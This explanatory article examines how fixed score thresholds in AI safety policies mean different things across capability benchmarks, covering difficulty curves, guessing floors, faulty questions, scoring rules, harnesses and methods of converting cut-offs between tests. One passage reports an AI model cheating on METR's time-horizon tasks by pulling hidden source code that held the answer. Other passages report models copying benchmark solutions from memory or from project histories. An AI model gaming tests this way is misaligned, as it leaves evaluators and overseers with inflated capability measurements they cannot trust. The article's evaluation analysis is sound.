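# What a fixed score threshold means on AI capability tests of different scale and size

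## What a score threshold is and why the same number can mean different things

A score threshold is a fixed number on a test of an AI model that triggers a decision when a result reaches it. Developers, outside evaluators and policy writers use these thresholds. A company may promise extra safeguards if its model scores above 50% on a test of biology skills, or a researcher may treat two models as different only if their scores are at least three points apart. A threshold copied from one test to another seldom means the same thing.

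A 50% limit would mean different things on two biology tests, LAB-Bench ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. In both, a model has to find an error planted in a written laboratory procedure. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for a company safety policy, gives reference scores of 79% for human experts on ProtocolQA and 38.4% for average experts on BioLP-Bench. It leaves the limits blank, so the 50% is only an illustration. A model that just reached the limit on ProtocolQA would still be 29 points below the experts, while a model could beat the average expert on BioLP-Bench by eleven points and still be under the limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA and 20% on BioLP-Bench, so it would be over the limit on the first test and far below it on the second.

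GPT-4o and the other models in these examples date from 2024 and serve only as illustrations. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a harder successor to LAB-Bench, reports that newer models have come close to the maximum score or passed human performance on several parts of the original test.

### How the template works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the template for developers whose models trail the leading ones. METR calls it an illustrative draft, not a recommendation, in its index *Published company policies*. The idea is that a developer should not have to pay for elaborate safety testing as long as a few cheap tests confirm that it is well behind the frontier.

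The template lists benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is the number this rule produces, most often the share of questions the model gets right. Some of the benchmarks measure general ability, and others measure skills closer to weapons, hacking or automated AI research. For each benchmark, the developer fills in a cut-off score, a fixed number that triggers a decision when a model's score reaches it. A model has to score below every cut-off, and the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

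The light regime ends when a model reaches any single cut-off. A designated person notifies the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation, and the developer starts a fuller evaluation. Its staff look for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do, and check that the model fails them even after a serious effort to make it succeed with extra training, better prompts and better tools. If they cannot show that the model lacks the ability, the developer must add safeguards or stop development and deployment until it has added them.

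Because crossing one cut-off is enough, where each one is set matters a lot. The table shows some of the reference scores that METR lists and the effect of applying a uniform 50% cut-off to them.

| Benchmark | What it contains | GPT-4o | Another reference score | GPT-4o against a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 91.0% | none listed | above |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 85.7% | 91.8% (o1) | above |
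| MATH | contest mathematics | 76.6% | 76.1% (Grok 2) | above |
| ProtocolQA | faulty lab procedures, multiple choice | 57.4% | 79% (human experts) | above |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 39.0% | 42.6% (o1) | below |
| BioLP-Bench | faulty lab procedures, short answers | 20% | 38.4% (average experts) | below |

GPT-4o's scores range from 20% to 91% across the tests. If every cut-off were set at 50%, the one on MMLU would be so low that it alone would send every model with a reference score on that test to the fuller evaluation. The one on BioLP-Bench would be so high that it would never affect the outcome.

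METR guards against this mistake by instructing the developer to set the cut-offs on the hazard-related tests significantly below the scores of both the human experts and the reference models. The same rule puts the cut-off somewhere under 57.4% on ProtocolQA and somewhere under 20% on BioLP-Bench.

### What a percentage leaves out

BioLP-Bench is probably the harder of the two biology tests, which would help explain the gap between their scores, but several other factors also affect the percentages.

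Every benchmark has a floor, the score expected from guessing. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 20%, according to the blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (the initials stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A score of 50% there is only 30 points above guessing. BioLP-Bench requires short written answers, so guessing should score close to zero. A benchmark also has a ceiling, the highest score reachable given its faulty questions. According to the same blog post, only 43% of the questions in the virology part of MMLU are error-free, so a virologist who answered every question correctly would sometimes be marked wrong.

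Changing the answer format can change experts' scores as well as models'. In December 2024, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a median expert score of 42% and a consensus score of 57%, compared with the 79% that experts had scored on the multiple-choice test. Some of the drop may be because different experts took the two tests. Still, with the same laboratory errors in the questions, a 50% threshold went from far below the expert score to above the median expert score.

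The two tests also used different kinds of experts. LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists and let them use the internet. Ivanov, who built BioLP-Bench, wrote in the discussion under *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that he had used graduate students because of limited funds, and that he was unsure whether the two groups were comparable. If PhD-level scientists would have done better on his test, 38.4% understates expert performance, and the contrast between the two tests is smaller than it looks.

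A score also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings through which a model takes a test. GPT-4o's two reference scores come from different settings. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI sampled 32 answers to each question and graded the most common one, while the BioLP-Bench figure comes from a single attempt at each question. Taking the most common answer usually raises a model's score, so part of the gap between 57.4% and 20% may come from the settings rather than the biology. Ivanov's own figures for GPT-4o were 53% and 17%, both a few points lower.

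Scores listed under the same model name can come from different versions of the model. METR's template lists o1-preview at 73.1% on ProtocolQA, below the experts' 79%, but that score belongs to a nearly finished version. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024 states, in the text beside the chart, that the finished version scored 81%, which is above the experts' score.

Halving the cut-off when moving from ProtocolQA to BioLP-Bench looks unsafe as a correction for difficulty. A commenter in the same online discussion suggested that BioLP-Bench might just be "twice as hard", since experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-Bench, and o1-preview scored 81% and 36%. Ivanov replied with two models that do not fit this pattern. An early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. GPT-4o was only five points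 ahead on ProtocolQA but got more than twice as many answers right on BioLP-Bench. Subtracting the guessing floor from the ProtocolQA scores leaves 28 points against 33, which does not remove the discrepancy. Two models are thin evidence, and nobody in the discussion, including Ivanov, could say what caused the difference. Still, the two tests seem to draw on partly different abilities, even though *K-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark paper, describes BioLP-Bench in terms that would fit ProtocolQA almost as well. It says that BioLP-Bench's builder injects errors into laboratory protocols and tests whether a model detects them.

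METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), another illustrative draft, uses 50% in a different sense. A model reaches the danger level for hacking when it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This threshold specifies how difficult the challenges are, which a 50% score on a question set does not, and it would mean something different if the challenges took experts ten minutes. For biological weapons, the draft contains no fixed score. METR instead presumes that a model has reached the danger level if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as three named models whose developers had already taken precautions (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think). This avoids choosing a percentage, but someone still has to decide how close counts as similar.

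### Three questions behind one number

Even if everyone used the same test, thresholds would still cause confusion because people use them to settle three different questions: whether a difference is real, whether anyone would notice it, and whether it changes the risk.

A difference between two scores, or between a score and a threshold, may be due to chance. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on 108 ProtocolQA questions, and it scored 57.4%, or 62 right answers. That is eight more than the 54 needed to reach a 50% cut-off, but a fresh set of 108 similar questions would give a somewhat different count. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score, built by a method that would capture the true score in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the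 two models were equally good. All three depend heavily on the number of questions, and none measures whether a gap is important, since even a trivial gap will be distinguishable from chance on a large enough test.

The usual tool for judging whether people would notice a difference between two models is a gap threshold, a fixed score gap above which someone treats the models as different. The score gap is the difference between the models' scores on the same test, in that test's units. No statistical calculation can show that users notice a gap of three points but not a gap of two. To find out, someone has to show people the models' outputs and ask them.

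For a safety policy, a difference in scores matters if it changes the risk, but a score is linked to risk only indirectly, through the capability it is meant to indicate. Most developers' policies start from a capability threshold, a description in words of an ability that requires stronger safeguards. By December 2025, nine of the twelve published policies contained such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. That description contains no percentage, so any cut-off score is an indicator that the developer chooses for it. A few developers, including xAI and Magic, rely on such benchmark scores more than the rest.

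Capabilities are in turn an indirect proxy for risk, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief says that a limit on the risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be more direct, but that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. It also lists as an open question how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

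The two steps weaken the evidence from high scores more than from low ones. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that a poor result on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. They point out that LAB-Bench's builders did not design it to measure dangerous abilities, and that someone attempting a real procedure could look up the correct published version, without the planted error. This difference supports a template like METR's, where low scores let a developer postpone costly tests and a high score only triggers them. It gives much less support to treating a score above 50% as proof of danger.

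An invented case shows how the three answers can differ. A developer compares its old model with a new one on two tests. The first has 10,000 general science questions, and the score rises from 62% to 64%. The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is very likely real. A user who asks twenty such questions a week would get one more right answer about every two and a half weeks, and would hardly notice. The new model is no more dangerous than the old one, because the extra right answers are textbook facts.

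The second test has 50 questions about a single laboratory step at which untrained people usually fail. The old model gets 10 right and the new one 15, a rise from 20% to 30%, which is five times the gap on the first test. Yet two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten, so the developer cannot tell whether the new model is better. Ordinary users never ask about the step and would notice no difference. But if the improvement is real, it could help untrained people get past the step, and that might change the risk.

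Under the three-point rule, the developer would dismiss the gap on the science test, which is almost certainly real, and act on the gap on the laboratory test, which may be due to chance. Under an eleven-point rule, the developer would dismiss both gaps, including the only one that could matter for safety.

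## How a test's questions and scoring rule set its scale

How much ability a test point represents depends on the difficulty of the questions, the floor, the ceiling, the scoring rule and the harness. A change in any of these can move a model across a cut-off score, or widen the gap between two models, even when the models themselves have not changed. A three-point rule therefore wrongly treats a point as a fixed amount of ability.

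### How difficulty bends the scale

Specialists in educational testing often describe a question with a logistic curve. It gives the probability p that a test-taker answers correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability here means latent ability, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from scores and places on the same scale as question difficulty. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and p, the probability of a correct answer, depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. This is the simplest version of the curve, and fuller versions allow some questions to separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others.

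In two invented tests, every question on test A has difficulty 0 and every question on test B has difficulty 2. A model's expected score on each test is therefore p, its probability of answering any one question on that test correctly.

| Ability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

A model of ability 2 scores 88% on A and 50% on B. Raising its ability to 3 adds about 7 points on A and 23 on B. The curve is steepest where the test's difficulty matches the model's ability. On A the model already answers most questions correctly, so it has less left to gain.

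A model therefore reaches a 50% cut-off at ability 0 on test A but only at ability 2 on test B. The meaning of a threshold for the gap between two models' scores also depends on the test. If one model has ability 2 and another scores three points higher, the second is ahead by about 0.32 units of ability on test A and 0.12 on test B. A model of ability 4 scores 98.2% on A, so no rival can score three points higher, however able it is.

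Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and the expected score is the average of the questions' curves, so the choice of questions determines the shape of the scale. On a test with half its questions from A and half from B, the model of ability 2 would score 69%, and one more unit of ability would add 15 points.

### The floor and the correction for guessing

The logistic curve runs down to zero, but a model that picks at random on a four-option multiple-choice test will get about 25% right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k) × floor, and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

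corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Correcting for guessing on the four-option test turns a raw score of 50% into (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 33%. A model needs a raw score of 62.5% for a corrected score of 50%. The correction also multiplies the gaps between scores and their random error by 4/3, so a gap of three raw points becomes four corrected points.

Differences in difficulty still affect scores after the correction. If tests A and B each had four options, the model of ability 2 would score 91% on A and 62.5% on B, because it would guess a quarter of the remaining answers correctly. The correction brings these scores back to 88% and 50%, which are still 38 points apart.

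The assumption that models guess blindly is also doubtful. A model that could rule out two of the four options on every question, but had to guess between the other two, would score 50%, and the formula would estimate that it could answer a third of the questions without guessing. Question writers often include tempting wrong options, and a model that tends to pick them can score below 25%, which gives a negative corrected score.

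### What the grader counts

In the tests discussed so far, every answer is either right or wrong. Many newer tests are for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. A single task may take a person an hour or more, and the test's builders have to decide how much credit to give for unfinished work. Their rules differ widely. *AgentTime* (2026), a paper on whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, lists the scoring rules of several benchmarks and multiplies each score by 100 to get a percentage. A score of 40% on PaperBench means that the agent earned 40% of the weighted marks for reproducing a research paper, while 40% on PostTrainBench means that a small model trained by the agent answered 40% of another test's questions correctly.

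The choice can matter a great deal even within one benchmark. OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim through an outdated web portal, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The grader checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. If s is the share of the credit that an agent earns on a task, and N is the number of tasks, then *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the two usual scores in this way:

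partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) / N

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The table gives both scores for the same runs. Most of the figures come from *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). The last two rows come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a family of models built to operate computers. "Batched" means the agent could take several actions before looking at the screen again.

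| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen-CUA | not stated | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | not stated | 21.2% | 53.3% |

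Under partial credit, a 50% cut-off would fall in the middle of this group. Under full completion, every model would be at least 28 points short of it. The scoring rule can even reverse the order of two models. With batched actions, Claude Opus 4.7 is 5.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on full completion and 0.6 points behind on partial credit. A three-point rule would call the first gap a real difference and ignore the second. (The larger gap amounts to five or six tasks, so chance may account for some of it.)

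A rough calculation shows why the two scores move so differently. Suppose each task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its partial score would be 95%, but it would finish only 25% of the tasks (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). Improving to 97% per checkpoint would raise the partial score by 2 points and the completion rate by 19. Real checkpoints aren't independent. If they were, a model with a partial score near 50% would finish almost no tasks, but these models finish some tasks and get stuck halfway through others.

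Companies do not always use the same scoring rule for their headline figures. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. Someone who compared this with the 20.6% in the benchmark paper's abstract would conclude that the best score had more than tripled since June. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a better comparison, though it comes from the full set of tasks and an earlier release of the benchmark.

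Scoring becomes harder still when a model cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

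| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

If a policy had set its cut-off at 40 hours, a working week, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. Discarding the attempts was not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

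### What the model works through

The harness can change a score as much as the scoring rule can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games, so a 50% threshold on this test is close to the average human score.

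The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on its non-public games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
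| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries. These additions affect the score more than reasoning effort does. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. A 50% cut-off would separate medium from high effort on the standard harness, but not on the adapter.

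OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the model's poor results to a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game again at every turn. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation fits the results ARC Prize later obtained with Astra.

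ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard one tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The gap between those scores is 92 points. When both models use the standard harness, it is 55 points, which is still very large.

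The higher of two valid scores is usually the right one to compare with a safety cut-off. METR's template requires a serious effort to make the model succeed, and a harness that wipes the model's memory does not meet that requirement.

Smaller settings also affect scores. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5% on a new test of turning 20 recent browser vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to a footnote, that figure is the result of a 300-turn limit, and the model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The turn limit would therefore have put the model below a 10% threshold. On OSWorld 2.0, batching added 4.3 points to Claude Opus 4.7's full-completion score but barely changed its partial score.

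### Faulty questions and the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether it works. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

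OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 82. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

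If no model could honestly solve the problems with those faults, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best model was three points below that ceiling, which might explain much of the slowdown. The true ceiling could be lower, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

Models can still score above such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory. An 85% cut-off on this test would mostly have selected models that had seen the answers.

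OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated agents with a human reviewer counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate team of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, well above the 70% ceiling one would expect if 30% of the tasks were broken.

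Part of the answer is that some faults make a task easier. If the hidden tests check too little, an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category and the engineers 9.4%. Without those tasks, the share that wrongly fails good solutions is about 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Both figures are close to the top of that range.

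The record score is still a few points above a ceiling of 75% to 77%. Lucky guesses about the hidden requirements may explain part of the excess, and copying may explain some of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models taking solutions from the projects' own change histories. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, dividing a score by an estimated ceiling does not correct it.

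Removing or correcting the bad questions is safer, but it creates a new scale. The research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier started with 50 problems and now has 43. A model that correctly answered a problem with a wrong answer key would have lost the point before and would earn it now, so its score could rise even if the model hadn't changed. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 97.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0% on the corrected tier. A cut-off chosen for the original version would need to be justified again for the corrected one.

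Evaluators also change a test's ceiling slightly when they run it. Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems that work on its own computers, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In *RSIAgent*, one of 82 OSWorld tasks failed during setup and counted as zero, which capped every score at 98.8%.

### Whether scores measure distances

These effects raise a more general doubt about whether the size of a score gap is meaningful. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmark scores can put models in a rough order but can't measure how far apart they are. To compare distances, she writes, a score would have to be proportional to the ability that people care about. A typical benchmark scores a mix of tasks by a rule such as "fraction completed", which doesn't guarantee that the score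 is proportional to ability. Depending on which tasks the builder chooses, the same gain in ability can raise the score a lot in one range and only a little in another.

Suppose half of a test's questions have difficulty 0 and the other half have difficulty 6. Under the logistic model, going from ability 3 to 4 raises the score by 5 percentage points, and going from 5 to 6 raises it by 12. On a graph of scores over time, steady progress in ability would look like a sudden acceleration.

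Her own example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its original three tiers. Solving half of them does not put a model halfway to automating mathematics. A new model that scores 20 points higher may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. Both cases produce the same score, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

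If Lizka is right, gap thresholds are undermined much more than cut-off scores. A three-point rule works only if three points represent the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. For a cut-off on a single test, it is enough that the test ranks models correctly, because the developer only checks whether a model is above or below the line.

She makes exceptions for scores with more natural units, such as METR's time horizons, studies of how much faster people work with AI help, and the profits an agent earns. She is also fairly relaxed about units that belong to the activity itself, such as chess ratings, and about unusually careful samples of tasks. Her example of such a sample is GDPval, which tries to represent real office work and compares models' output with that of humans.

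A statistical model can convert scores to a scale with equal steps, but the steps are equal because of the curve the model assumes. In the logistic model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. The AI model that improved from ability 2 to 3 went from odds of 7.4 to 20 on test A and from 1 to 2.7 on test B. Its odds rose by the same factor on both tests, even though it gained 7 points on A and 23 on B. Indices that combine many benchmarks rely on this idea. A different S-shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well but space the AI models differently, and the result would still measure skill at answering test questions. Lizka is sceptical of such indices for related reasons, though she says she is unsure.

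A better objection is that people sometimes want to know the share of tasks completed. If a company samples 1,000 of its own customer requests at random, a model that improves from 50% to 60% can handle another tenth of the requests, and a ten-point gain anywhere else on the scale means the same. Her third exception already allows for this. How many existing benchmarks come close to this case is an empirical question that she does not claim to have answered. She admits that she does not know how warped current benchmarks are and that she has no real background in benchmarking or statistics.

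She seems too confident in natural units. Hours are a real unit, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon went from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how cheating was treated. Equal gains in hours also may not be equal gains in ability. If a model's time horizon grew from 5 hours to 11, that step would be larger in hours than all the progress from zero to 5, but few people would call one new version of a model a bigger advance than everything before it. Counting doublings instead of hours avoids this result, but that is also a choice of scale.

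Even the ordering of models is less secure than Lizka's summary suggests, as the reversal between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0 shows. She notes a similar case from December 2025, when one Google model seemed to solve about 60% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers and 5% in the hardest, while another seemed to solve about 40% and 20%. Which model ranks higher depends on how many hard problems the test contains.

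## Converting a threshold from one test to another

Linking means converting scores on one test into comparable scores on another. A developer needs it when its policy sets a threshold on a benchmark that has become too easy. An auditor needs it to compare two companies that test the same ability in different ways.

The simplest method is to stretch one score range onto the other, so that a cut-off 60% of the way up the old test goes 60% of the way up the new one. This assumes that the two tests are equally hard all along the range, which can be misleading. The IAPP, which certifies privacy professionals, sets the pass mark on its exams at 300 out of 500, but passing takes roughly 66% to 83% correct answers rather than 60%, according to *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), a study of how language models do on these exams.

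Drawing a straight line through the scores of models that have taken both tests works better, but only near those models' scores. On the invented tests A and B from the previous section, models of ability 1 and 3 score 73% and 95% on A, and 27% and 73% on B. A line through those two points converts a threshold of 88% on A to 58% on B, although the right answer is 50%, and converts a threshold of 50% on A to minus 21% on B.

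### Matching scores by rank

Educational testing has an older method, equipercentile linking. It pairs each score on the old test with the score on the new test that the same share of test-takers exceed. If F(x) is the share who score x or less on the old test, and G(y) is the share who score y or less on the new one, a cut-off x converts to

y = G⁻¹(F(x))

where G⁻¹ finds the score that belongs to a given share. The method uses only ranks, so it needs no assumption about the shape of either scale.

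For example, two of the eight OSWorld 2.0 results in the previous section exceed 50% in partial credit. On full completion, two exceed any cut-off from 18.5% to just under 20.6%, so a 50% cut-off on partial credit converts to a full-completion cut-off in that range. However, matching cut-offs this way does not guarantee that the same models pass both. Four results exceed 49.2% in partial credit and four exceed 18.2% on full completion, but GPT-5.5 is only in the first group and Qwen-CUA only in the second.

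Testing specialists treat two tests as interchangeable only if both measure the same construct (the underlying ability) and are equally reliable. The conversion between their scores must also be symmetric, so that converting a score and then converting it back returns the original. It must also be the same whichever population of test-takers supplies the data.

Converting a threshold requires that both tests measure the same thing, and AI benchmarks often don't meet this requirement. Even two with the same label may have little in common. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what the questions in 20 benchmarks demand of a test-taker. A set of civil service exam questions that is supposed to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning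 about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate a good model from a better one.

Equal reliability is also rare. A reliable test gives a model nearly the same score when someone swaps the questions for others of the same kind, and reliability depends a lot on the number of questions. Luck spreads scores out more on a short test than on a long one. Equipercentile linking still pairs the score that only the top 5% exceed on the short test with the equivalent score on the long test, even though the short-test score reflects more luck.

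Whether a threshold returns to its original value when converted to another test and back depends on the conversion method rather than the tests. Equipercentile linking is symmetric in this sense by construction, but predicting one score from another is not. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction for a model two standard deviations above average on one test is 1.6 standard deviations above average on the other. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28. Repeated conversions by prediction would move the threshold closer to the average.

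*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence for the last condition. On GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than their general ability predicted, while Gemini models did better. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. A conversion between these two benchmarks would therefore depend on whose models supplied the data.

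Two random samples from one pool of questions, run with the same harness and scoring rule, could meet all of these conditions. Two separately built benchmarks are unlikely to meet them all, so linking their scores can give only a rough correspondence.

Converting a threshold requires models with scores on both tests, and these are scarce. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a score. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, so the models with scores on any given pair are not a random sample.

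### Converting through a latent ability

A statistical model can connect two tests that few models have both taken, as long as other tests link them. Ho and his co-authors, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use a version of the logistic curve in which each benchmark has its own slope:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability here means a model's latent ability. A benchmark's slope is steep when its tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

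Converting a cut-off takes two steps. If c is the cut-off on the old test, solving the equation for capability gives the level at which a model should reach it:

capability at cut-off = old difficulty + ln(c / (1 − c)) / old slope

Putting that capability into the curve of the new test gives the converted cut-off:

new cut-off = 1 / (1 + exp(−new slope × (capability at cut-off − new difficulty)))

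Suppose the old test has difficulty 1.8 and slope 3, and the new one has difficulty 2.2 and slope 4. These values are invented, but the capability scale is the one Ho and colleagues use, where GPT-4o is at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

| Cut-off on the old test | Capability at cut-off | Cut-off on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | 17% |
| 70% | 2.08 | 38% |
| 80% | 2.26 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.53 | 79% |

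The converted cut-off is 33 points lower at the top of the table and 11 points lower at the bottom, so no fixed deduction would work. A gap threshold of three points likewise becomes about six points on the new test for models that score around 80% on the old one, and about two points for models around 50%. (Researchers can also match gaps by how often they agree with human raters, which does not require a latent ability.)

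The conversion is most vulnerable to error in the estimate of the new test's difficulty. If that difficulty could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.4, the 80% cut-off converts to anything from 74% down to 37%. Even an error of 0.2 units matters, because Ho and his co-authors found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other. By their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon, 0.2 units is also about a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete.

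Difficulty estimates are least certain for new benchmarks, and they probably tend to be too high. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the difficulty. If the new test's true difficulty were 2.0 instead of 2.2, the converted cut-off of 56% would be too low and would trigger the policy early. The same error is more serious when converting from the hard test to the easy one. A 50% cut-off on the hard test would convert to 77% on the easy one when it should be 65%, so a model could pass the intended level of ability without triggering the policy.

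### How well the curves fit

The published fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and excludes models with three or fewer scores. It explains 86% of the variation in scores. The mean squared error is 0.0098, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 percentage points. Even if the difficulties and slopes were exactly right, a model exactly at the old threshold could easily score ten points above or below the converted one.

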